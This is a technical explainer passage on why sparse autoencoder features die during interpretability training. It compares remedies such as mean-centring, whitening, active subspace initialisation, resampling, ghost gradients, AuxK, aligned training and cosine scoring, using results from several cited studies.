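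The result also depends on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues normalised each token's activation before computing γ. Otherwise, a few very long activations can inflate ‖σ‖ and hide a large offset. Normalising doesn't change which features score highest, because it multiplies all of a token's feature scores by the same constant. Without normalisation, the correlation across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, so γ would have ranked its layers in roughly the wrong order.

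The formulas also assume that each feature's signal follows a normal distribution. Some real activations have heavier tails, so extreme signals are more common and activate some features that the formulas predict are dead. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically about 8 standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.26 under a normal distribution. Setting C to 8 lowers the predicted rate of death by ReLU at γ = 15 from 38.8% to 29.7%. In the affected layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, a smaller protein model, Simon and colleagues found 5 to 15% fewer features dead by ReLU than the formula predicts. The error was larger in layers with higher kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are, so researchers can check for this problem by measuring kurtosis before training an SAE.

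### Why training corrects the offset so slowly

The offset b_pre could remove the shift. With b_pre included, the shift is w_i · (μ − b_pre), which is zero when b_pre equals the mean μ. In *Training SAEs*, a guide for practitioners, Stevens (2025) starts this offset at zero and advises readers not to worry about subtracting the mean, because the SAE can learn it.

That is good advice when γ is small. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic experiments, b_pre reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was about 20, it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps. When γ was 30 or more, it reached 50 to 70%, and 75 to 90% of features were still dead.

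Features that are dead because TopK never selects them can revive even if b_pre doesn't change. The features that fire on every input learn to reproduce the mean, and then their activations shrink. This lowers the score needed to reach the top k, so dead features begin to fire. At γ = 20, revival took about 200,000 steps with b_pre fixed.

Features dead by ReLU never revived when b_pre was fixed. Their number grew at first because the shrinking activations pushed some features' scores below zero. These new deaths offset about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. AuxK prevents many of these new deaths at moderate γ, but it helps little at high γ because it doesn't speed up b_pre.

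b_pre is slow partly because the offset is large. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, over 100,000 steps, each entry of b_pre can move by about 10. AlphaFold3's mean activation has a length of about 80,000 over 384 dimensions, or about 4,000 per dimension if spread evenly, so b_pre would cover about 0.25% of the distance. Simon and colleagues found that it covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

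Encoder weights don't have this problem because the input multiplies them. On a dimension with a value of 4,000, changing a weight by 0.01 changes the feature's score by 40. Live features can therefore reproduce the mean long before b_pre does, and once they have, little error remains to push b_pre towards it. When the researchers froze all the features at γ = 20, b_pre reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, compared with only about 87% after a million steps of normal training.

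Recovery therefore depends on the actual size of the mean as well as on γ. Layer 9 of ESM3 has about the same γ as AlphaFold3, and about 98% of features were dead at the start on both. But ESM3's mean activation is only about 500 long. After the same amount of training, 83% of features were dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3. (AlphaFold3's rate of 72% comes from a different experiment, which used auxiliary losses.)

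### Starting from the mean

The remedy is to set b_pre to the mean before training starts. This has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every activation and adds no computation at run time. In untrained SAEs, this mean-centring reduced dead features from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. During training on layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead features stayed near zero with centring, while an ordinary SAE finished with about 75% dead and one with AuxK finished with about 25%. On GPT-2, where γ is low, centring made little difference.

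The features that centring keeps alive also capture known concepts. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a protein database, and counted those that at least one feature could predict accurately (an F1 score above 0.7).

| Dictionary width | Concepts captured without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

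The smallest centred dictionary captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. The researchers chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because those concepts had shown at least moderate results on ESM2. The share captured would probably be lower on the full list, but this choice doesn't obviously favour centring.

Centring is less reliable for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature fires only above a learned threshold. On AlphaFold3, centring removed all the dead features from such an SAE, but more than 640 features fired per input instead of the target of 64, so the SAE was much less sparse than intended.

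The ordinary mean can also be a bad choice of centre. In a few models, a small number of tokens have extremely long activations, which pull the mean away from where most activations lie. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. On 15 of their 19 models the choice made no practical difference. On the other four, it changed the initial death rate a great deal:

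| Model and layer | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0% |

Setting the other offset, b_enc, can have a similar effect. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, run a sample of data through the untrained SAE and choose each feature's entry in b_enc so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/n of inputs, where n is the number of features. With a million features, each would start by firing on 1% of inputs. This compensates for each feature's shift individually. Conerly and colleagues think this initialization is important for avoiding dead features, though they hadn't tested most of their training choices separately.

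Normalising the activations is an unreliable substitute. When Simon and colleagues normalised each activation vector to a standard length on ESM3, the share of dead features fell to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without any preprocessing. A different kind of normalisation solved the problem in OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations*, an account of training SAEs on a model of birdsong. About 80% of features were dead from the start because one of the 1,024 activation dimensions had values between about 2,500 and 4,600, while most of the others stayed between −10 and 10. Recording the activations after one of the model's own normalisation steps fixed this. That step multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, and the weight for the outlier was close to zero, so the step removed it. Rescaling the whole vector would have kept the outlier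 large relative to the rest. However, an SAE trained this way describes the input to a feed-forward block rather than the residual stream itself.

### Activations that fill only part of the space

Centring did not solve the problem on the middle layer of Evo1, a genomic model, where 73% of features were still dead at the start of training and about 58% after it. Four of the layer's 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. Because the activations vary mostly along so few directions, the scores of different features rise and fall together. If the activations varied along only one direction, the same 64 features would have the highest scores on every input on one side of the mean, and another 64 on every input on the other side, so only 128 of the 8,192 features would ever fire.

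Effective rank measures how many directions the activations really use. To compute it, we subtract the mean and find the singular values s_1, …, s_r of the matrix of activations, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. We divide each by their sum and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

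If the activations vary equally in all d directions, the effective rank is d. If they vary along only one, it is 1.

This is the definition in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Simon and colleagues use variances instead of singular values, which gives lower numbers for the same data. For two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first definition gives 1.75 and the second gives 1.38, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

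Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs, the vectors that attention blocks add to the residual stream, have an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the outputs of feed-forward blocks (MLPs) and the residual stream itself. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. The heads write into overlapping parts of the space, so together they cover less of it.

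They describe the pattern as universal, but some of their results are exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, attention outputs had a higher effective rank (1,122) than the residual stream (990). The same was true of Qwen3-8B on computer code.

Low effective rank tends to go with dead features. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions:

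| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

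Within each layer, the attention output always has more dead features. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, 45.7% of features are dead in layer 15 and only 0.3% in layer 23. A mean offset might account for some of the difference, since these SAEs subtract nothing from the activations before encoding and start with all offsets at zero. Wang and colleagues say it is unresolved whether low rank causes dead features.

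### Active subspace initialisation

Wang and colleagues' remedy, active subspace initialisation (ASI), leaves the activations alone and changes only where the features start:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Find the principal components and keep the first d_init of them, usually 768 out of 4,096, as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw random decoder vectors as usual, then replace each vector d_i with its projection onto the subspace, VVᵀd_i.
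4. Copy each decoder vector to the matching encoder vector, and train as normal.

Simon and colleagues suggest that this makes the competition for the top k fairer at the start. Judging by the algebra, at least part of the effect seems to come from the decoder instead. If the activations lay entirely inside the subspace, projecting an encoder vector onto it would not change its scores, because the removed part never contributed to them. The decoder would change much more. On average, only 768/4,096, or 19%, of a random vector's squared length lies in a given 768-dimensional subspace, so without the projection, most of what a feature added to the reconstruction when it fired would be error. This is only a rough picture, because real activations do vary outside the first 768 components.

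When Wang and colleagues projected onto a random subspace instead, the SAEs were worse on every measure. Any d_init between 256 and 2,048 worked reasonably well. The table compares ASI with a standard TopK SAE and one with AuxK, all on attention outputs. Each entry gives the number of dead features, followed by the normalized error.

| Model and layer | Standard | AuxK | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 (0.334) | 55 (0.322) | 4 (0.317) |
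| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 (0.329) | 98 (0.298) | 5,308 (0.289) |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 (0.301) | 66 (0.281) | 566 (0.281) |

ASI has the lowest error in each row (on Qwen3-8B the difference from AuxK is too small to show), but not always the fewest dead features. On layer 7, it has a lower error than AuxK despite having more than 5,000 dead features, so some features AuxK keeps alive must add little to the reconstruction.

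The method's best-known result comes from an SAE with 1 million features, where ASI combined with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimiser, cut the death rate from 87% to below 1%. At that width, ASI alone had a lower reconstruction error than AuxK but left more dead features.

SparseAdam addresses one way features die during training. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and updates them even on steps when a feature doesn't fire. These averages are out of date when the feature fires again, so its next update can be far too large and may permanently stop it from firing. With Adam's usual settings, a feature that fires after a long inactive period moves by about three times the learning rate in one step and keeps moving on the following steps. SparseAdam updates the averages only on steps when the feature has a gradient.

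ASI has little effect on activations that already fill most of the space, such as the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. It also fails when training starts with many active features per input (a high L0) and gradually reduces their number, because the features drift out of the subspace in the meantime. In that case, Wang and colleagues recommend training on a lower-dimensional version of the activations until L0 reaches its target range, then returning to the full space.

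Extremely low-rank activations are also a problem. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that ASI barely reduced dead features with a d_init in the recommended range, because one or two components still dominated the other 766 or so. ASI worked only with a d_init of 1 or 2, which puts every feature on the same line or plane and defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### PCA whitening

Whitening changes the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, subtract the mean μ and compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the dimensions vary together. They split it into EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal components and the diagonal of D holds their variances. The whitened activation is

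$$\tilde{x} = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

Multiplying by Eᵀ expresses the activation in terms of the principal components, and multiplying by D^(−1/2) divides each component by its standard deviation. A small constant added to the variances avoids division by almost zero. The SAE encodes and decodes in this whitened space. Multiplying its output by ED^(1/2) and adding μ turns it back into an ordinary activation.

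Whitening brought the initial death rate to zero on every model that Simon and colleagues tested, including Evo1. On Evo1 they also tried partial whitening, which shrinks the differences in variance without removing them. Dead features became steadily rarer as the variances became more equal, and disappeared about 60% of the way to full whitening. This is better evidence that uneven variance causes the deaths than a correlation would be. Giving each original dimension the same variance still left 49% of features dead, because the dimensions remained correlated.

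Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, by their definition, is below about 2% of the dimension, and centring alone otherwise. They looked at the layer of each model where centring left the most dead features, and eight of these 19 layers were below the 2% threshold. Centring left more than 20% of features dead on five of the eight, but at most 2.3% on the other three. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to check for dead features before deciding to whiten.

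The drawback of whitening is that it can change what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If the loss compares whitened activations, an error in a direction that hardly varies counts as much as one in a direction with 1,000 times the variance. Sarawatula and Klindt convert the output back before computing the loss, so the errors should keep their original weights. Simon and colleagues nevertheless attribute Sarawatula and Klindt's results to this reweighting.

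Whitening worsened reconstruction for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, reducing explained variance from 83.7% to 79.4% and the share of loss recovered from 99.0% to 96.8%. But accuracy at detecting a known concept from a single feature rose from 75.4% to 80.9%. Scores on two tests of whether features separate related concepts did not change significantly for TopK SAEs, but both improved for ReLU SAEs.

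When one direction dominates the variance, removing only that direction may be enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that even after centring, the first principal component carried up to 99.9% of the activation variance in language models. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that component. Whitening reduced the error outside it by 39.4% but raised total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Removing only the first component before training and adding it back to the SAE's output reduced the error outside it by 37.6% and also lowered total error. However, Delisle and Tan compared reconstruction rather than dead features. On Evo1, where four components carry nearly all the variance, removing one would probably not be enough.

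## How can training keep features alive?

Centring the activations stops a mean offset from killing features before training, but features can also die later. Revival methods either replace a dead feature's weights or add a second loss that trains it. More recent methods change the encoder so that fewer features die.

### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues replaced the weights. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of 1 million steps, they did the following:

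1. List the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. For each dead feature, draw one vector from the sample, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. Rescale this vector to length one and use it as the feature's new decoder vector.
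5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with 20% of the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, and set the feature's entry in b_enc to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for all the changed weights.

Resampling replaces a dead feature with a new one that starts in a direction the SAE reconstructs badly. Because the new feature's encoder vector is short, it fires only weakly at first and doesn't disturb the other features much. Resampling lowered the loss and produced more interpretable features, and it worked better than giving dead features new random weights. But it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if it was done too often.

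Resampling missed features that fired extremely rarely. In one SAE, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fired about once in 100,000 tokens and another that fired about once in 10 million. Almost all the features in the more active cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the less active one were. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would fire about ten times within the 12,500-step window, so it would almost never count as dead.

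In a replication published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half of the features in his SAE had almost the same encoder vector. On one input, 95% of these features fired together. Neither counting dead features nor searching for similar decoder vectors would have revealed the problem, because the features did fire and their decoder vectors differed.

### Ghost gradients

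In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton, also at Anthropic, proposed training dead features on the part of the activation that the SAE had missed, e = x − x̂. They counted a feature as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. With s_i for the score of feature i before the activation function, the dead features produce their own reconstruction of e:

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{s_i}\,d_i, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}} = \|e - c\,g\|^2, \qquad c = \frac{\|e\|}{2\|g\|}$$

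In e^{s_i}, e is the exponential constant. The factor c makes the dead features' output half as long as the error. The method then rescales L_ghost to the size of the main loss and adds it to the total. Training treats both scaling factors as constants when it computes gradients.

The exponential replaces ReLU, which would set negative scores to zero and block their gradients. Suppose the SAE's error is (2, 0), and the only dead feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and a score of −5. The exponential gives an activation of 0.0067, which c scales up to 1, leaving an error of (1, 0). The gradient with respect to the score is then −2, so training raises the score. Because the dead features' output is always shorter than the error, a feature that points in a useful direction tends to keep getting a gradient that raises its score until it fires.

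SAEs trained with ghost gradients had few dead features and often none. With the same number of live features, they did as well as or better than SAEs trained with resampling. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Jermyn and Templeton pointed out that very large SAEs could have more than 50% dead features even with resampling. An SAE with 1 million features, half of them dead, takes about as much computation to train as one with 500,000 live features and ghost gradients.

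In February 2024, Conerly reported that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so all features had received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that some of the benefit of ghost gradients had little to do with dead features. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models, but they made little difference in early experiments on larger models.

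By April, Conerly and colleagues had stopped using both resampling and ghost gradients, because less than 1% of their features were dead at the end of training. They had changed several other things:

- The L1 penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so decoder vectors no longer need a fixed length.
- Each encoder vector starts as a copy of its decoder vector.
- The penalty increases from zero over the first 5% of training.
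- The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%.

They considered the new penalty the most important change but had not tested every choice separately. In wide dictionaries, their old method had often produced many dead or nearly identical features, so the changes may have reduced redundancy too. They had trained SAEs with up to a few million features. The low death rate might not hold at greater widths, since 22 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's later dictionary were dead.

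### AuxK

Gao and colleagues also train dead features on the SAE's error, but at much lower cost. For each input, AuxK takes the k_aux dead features with the largest scores and adds up their contributions:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i\,d_i, \qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$$

Here D is the set of chosen dead features. The usual settings are k_aux = 512 and α = 1/32. AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses the encoder's scores, which are the most compute-intensive part.

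In the earlier example with five features, feature 5 had the decoder vector (1, 0, 0) and a score of 0.65, and the SAE had missed (0.1, 0, 0). Under AuxK, the feature would contribute (0.65, 0, 0), which is too much, so training would lower its score on that input. On an input where the SAE missed (2, 0, 0), training would raise the score towards 2, perhaps enough to reach the top k. A dead feature therefore becomes active again when correcting a large error raises its score into the top k.

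Gao and colleagues found that AuxK's exact settings mattered little. Adam may be part of the reason, because its step size hardly depends on the size of the gradients. A dead feature gets gradients only from AuxK, so multiplying them all by 1/32 should barely change its steps.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with about 2 million features on GPT-2 small and found that up to 90% of the features died without any remedy. They attribute most of the reduction in dead features to AuxK and to tied initialisation, in which each encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector. With either or both, the number of dead features generally rose early in training and then fell. The GPT-4 dictionary with 7% dead features used both, and its training stopped before convergence, so a longer run might have left fewer.

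Tied initialisation may help because of the form of the encoder's gradient, −2(d_i · e)(x − b_pre). Early in training, the reconstruction lacks most of the activation, so the error e points roughly the same way as x − b_pre. If a feature fires and its encoder and decoder vectors are parallel, d_i · e is therefore usually positive, and training strengthens the feature's response to that input. If the vectors are unrelated, d_i · e is negative about half the time. Training then weakens the response, and the feature may eventually stop firing.

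These results don't show that AuxK revives more features than resampling. Gao and colleagues resampled dead features four times in their ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small, and those SAEs had about as few dead features as the TopK SAEs, or fewer.

### The features that AuxK can't revive

AuxK can't directly revive a feature whose score is negative on every input. It applies ReLU before adding up the dead features' contributions, so such a feature has zero activation and gets no gradient from this loss either. These features are common when the activations have a large mean offset (a high γ).

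In Simon and colleagues' synthetic experiments, AuxK mainly helped by preventing new deaths by ReLU. Features with positive scores that never reached the top k revived about as quickly without it, even though AuxK should be most useful for them. When γ was 30 or more, most of the features with permanently negative scores had negative scores from the start, so AuxK had fewer deaths to prevent.

On the worst of the real models, more than 75% of features stayed dead with AuxK. AuxK did better on synthetic data with γ = 40, where it left about as few dead features as centring did after around 800,000 steps. With centring, there were almost none from the beginning.

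Ghost gradients can in principle update features with negative scores, but the exponential gives much more weight to those closest to zero. A feature with a score of −10 gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one with a score of 0.

Resampling can also revive these dead features, because it replaces their weights, but with a large offset it could make them redundant. At γ = 15, two activations typically have a cosine similarity of γ²/(γ² + 1) = 0.996. New decoder vectors copied from activations that still include the mean would therefore all point in nearly the same direction.

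### Helping features before they die

AuxK doesn't help a feature that fires once every few million tokens, because the feature doesn't count as dead. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, argues that such features get few updates, so they remain less useful, fire even less often and eventually die.

To identify dying features, Ayonrinde ranks features by how often they fire. In published SAEs, the frequency of the feature at rank i is roughly proportional to 1/(i + β), a form of Zipf's law. On GPT-2 small, β is about 6.8. A feature counts as dying if it is among the 25% that fire least and fires less than 60% as often as the formula predicts. An extra loss, aux_zipf_loss, then trains dying features on the SAE's error, as AuxK does for dead features.

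Ayonrinde also changes how the SAE selects active features. Suppose a batch has three tokens and the SAE has three features, with these scores:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Token B | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Token C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A TopK SAE with k = 1 picks feature 1 for every token, so features 2 and 3 get no gradient. A Mutual Choice SAE keeps the three largest scores anywhere in the table, as BatchTopK does, so it picks feature 1 for tokens A and B and feature 2 for token A. A Feature Choice SAE instead picks the highest-scoring tokens for each feature. With one token per feature, feature 1 fires on token B, and features 2 and 3 fire on token A. Every feature gets a gradient, although token C has no active features.

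Feature Choice gives more tokens to features that fire more often, following the Zipf curve. Giving every feature the same number of tokens lowered loss recovered by more than 10%. Ayonrinde trains a Mutual Choice SAE with both auxiliary losses, then optionally fine-tunes it with Feature Choice and no auxiliary loss. The resulting SAEs recovered more of the loss than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

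Ayonrinde reports no dead features for Feature Choice SAEs with 16 million and 34 million features, compared with 7% and 64.7% in earlier SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. But the experiments that the paper describes used GPT-2 small and 3,072 to 24,576 features, so the comparison is between different models as well as different methods.

A death rate of zero is also weak evidence of a method's quality if the method forces every feature to fire. With 24,576 features, 0.8% of them active per token, and the fitted Zipf curve, the method makes even the rarest feature fire about once in 1,000 tokens during training. If the corresponding concept appears once in 100,000 tokens, at least 99% of the feature's activations are mistakes.

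### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to prevent deaths by linking each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector. They define the alignment score as the dot product of the two:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot d_i$$

In trained SAEs, these scores form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. A score of 1 is a natural target because perfect reconstruction by a single feature implies it. If one feature with no offsets reconstructs x perfectly, then x = (w · x)d. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · x = (w · x)(w · d), so w · d = 1. The feature's encoder then reads back exactly as much of its direction as its decoder writes.

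In one SAE, features with higher alignment scores were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (correlation 0.65). They also tended to have better automated interpretability scores, but the correlation was only 0.32, so alignment accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those scores. Bricken and colleagues had already used the same dot product, along with firing rate and b_enc, to separate interpretable features from those that almost never fired.

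Aligned training forces every alignment score to equal 1. Instead of training the encoder vector w directly, it trains a free vector v and adds just enough of the decoder vector d to meet the constraint:

$$w = v + \alpha d, \qquad (v + \alpha d)\cdot d = 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \alpha = \frac{1 - v\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}$$

In two dimensions, take d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and v = (0.5, −1). Their dot product is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so α = 1.5 and

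$$w = (0.5, -1) + 1.5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2)$$

The alignment score is now 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. Suppose the input activation is x = 3d = (1.8, 2.4). With v as the encoder vector, the score would be −1.5 and the feature would not fire. With w, the score is 3.0, which is the feature activation needed to reconstruct x perfectly.

The constraint fixes only the part of the encoder vector that lies along d. The rest, here (0.8, −0.6), can still vary. Bricken and colleagues observed that features with similar decoder vectors often have encoder vectors that tilt away from each other, which helps the SAE distinguish them. Setting w equal to d would prevent this tilt. When Brzozowski and Chung tried it, the SAEs had fewer dead features but worse reconstruction.

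Experiments compared aligned training with standard training on SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Each SAE was trained on 50 million tokens, using activations from layer 8 of Pythia 160M or layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At the smallest width, about 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs, and almost none were dead in aligned ones. Aligned training also reduced dead features in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma. At equal sparsity, the aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better on both models. Two aligned SAEs trained from different random starting points also had more similar dictionaries than two standard ones.

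A baseline of 20% dead features is fairly easy to beat. Conerly and colleagues had less than 1% with the same kind of penalty and no revival method, although they used different models and much more training data. AuxK would be a harder test, since it also removes nearly all dead features on many language models.

Aligned training prevents features from dying but can't revive dead ones, because v, d and b_enc all have zero gradients when a feature is off for every input. The constraint also doesn't remove a mean offset. If the activations in the example had a mean of (−100, 0) and varied by only about 1 in each dimension, the feature would score about −140 on every input. Brzozowski and Chung tested language models, but not the protein models where such offsets are severe.

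To check whether aligned SAEs had more useful features, Brzozowski and Chung trained a classifier to predict a property such as profession from data where profession is correlated with gender. They then switched off the features that represented gender and measured the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs did better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective. The Gemma result doesn't fit this explanation, because a higher L0 means that an SAE is less selective.

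The constraint also makes the alignment score useless as a measure of quality, because every feature in an aligned SAE scores 1, including any that are still uninterpretable. In a standard SAE, a score near zero is a sign that a feature may be an artefact.

### Scoring by direction

A feature's score depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. With x_c for the activation after subtracting the offset, and θ for the angle between x_c and the encoder vector,

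$$w_i\cdot x_c = \|w_i\|\,\|x_c\|\cos\theta$$

*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that an activation's length should count for less. Many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard length before the next block reads it, so length has little effect on the model's computation. In the paper's tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, swapping the directions of pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

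Their cosine-scored SAE fixes the length of the encoder vectors at one and uses

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos\theta + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

Both a and b are learned parameters. When a = 1, the score equals the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and when a = 0, length has no effect on the score. The table shows one feature's scores on two tokens, with b and b_enc set to zero.

| Token | Length | cos θ | Score at a = 1 | Score at a = 0.26 | Score at a = 0 |
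|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 1.46 | 0.8 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 0.66 | 0.2 |

The ordinary score is higher on token B, although token A matches the feature's direction much better. In a BatchTopK SAE, all the tokens in a batch share the available places, so long activations can take places from better matches.

The SAE still needs some information about length to reconstruct the activation at full size. Training collapsed when Naihin and Stambler fixed *a* at zero. When they let the SAE learn one shared value, it settled at about 0.26. In another version, each feature learned its own value, and these averaged about 0.08, with none above 0.5. Fixing the length of the encoder vectors was also essential, because without it 93% of features died in one test.

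To see how the new score affects dead features, they switched AuxK off and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 50 million tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with a separate a for each feature:

| Layer | Dead, ordinary score | Dead, cosine score | Gain in explained variance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 |

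With a single shared a, the cosine score did slightly worse than the ordinary score at layer 18, leaving 85.3% of features dead. On Gemma 2 2B, 54 to 69% of features were dead with the ordinary score and at most 0.1% with the cosine score. All these SAEs used tied initialisation and started b_pre at the geometric median of the activations, so those two precautions weren't enough to prevent dead features.

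With AuxK on, these differences disappeared. In SAEs with 65,536 features trained on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, almost no features were dead with either score, and both SAEs explained about 77% of the variance. The encoders look equally good if judged only by those two measures.

But the SAEs differed in how well their best single feature could detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 66.7% with the ordinary score and 81.3% with the cosine score. The cosine score did better on seven of the eight, and the average gain was still 9.1 percentage points without the language and code datasets, where it was largest. Almost all features were alive in both dictionaries, so the number of live features can't explain this gap.

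A larger reduction in dead features doesn't predict a larger gain in detection accuracy. On Gemma, the cosine score removed nearly all dead features when AuxK was off, but with AuxK on, it raised detection accuracy by only 3.4 points. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, it lowered the death rate by only about 10 points but raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The runs differed in width and training length, so this comparison is rough.

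Many live features also seem to be of little use for finding concepts. Only about 20% of the features in each Qwen3-8B dictionary passed an automated interpretability test. Naihin and Stambler looked for pairs of features, one from each dictionary, that fired on similar tokens and had similar decoder vectors. Of the 64,450 live features in the ordinary SAE, 55,789 had no match, and 86% of these features' activations were on the longest quarter of the activation vectors. Adding the unmatched features to the matched ones barely improved concept detection, though they may still represent something that the eight datasets don't test.

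Naihin and Stambler conclude that about 87% of the accuracy gap comes from features that the ordinary SAE never learned. Another of their experiments makes this less clear. When they kept a trained SAE's weights fixed and swapped only the scoring formula, detection accuracy depended on the new formula, not the one used in training. If switching to the cosine score improves an ordinary SAE's concept detection without retraining, some of the useful directions must already have been in its weights.

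Competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation either, because the cosine score also improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points in TopK SAEs, where tokens don't compete. Each token has its own k active features, and the length of its activation vector multiplies the encoder's dot products for all features equally. Ordinary encoder vectors can differ in length, which gives some features an advantage on every token. The cosine score removes this advantage, which may account for part of the gain.

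Naihin and Stambler recommend cosine scoring as the default for models that normalise their activations, but their results include exceptions. On sentiment, the ordinary score was 3.5 points better. Cosine scoring's advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, which rescales each activation and also subtracts the mean of its entries. When they randomly varied the lengths of the activations, explained variance fell by 4.5 to 5.8% with the cosine score, compared with 1.8 to 3.4% with the ordinary score.

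## Why do separate experts learn the same features?

The remedies described so far keep features alive, but the encoder still has to score every feature on every input. A mixture-of-experts SAE avoids this by running only some of its experts on each input. An input can't use features from experts that don't run on it, so several experts may have to learn the same feature.

### Mixtures of experts

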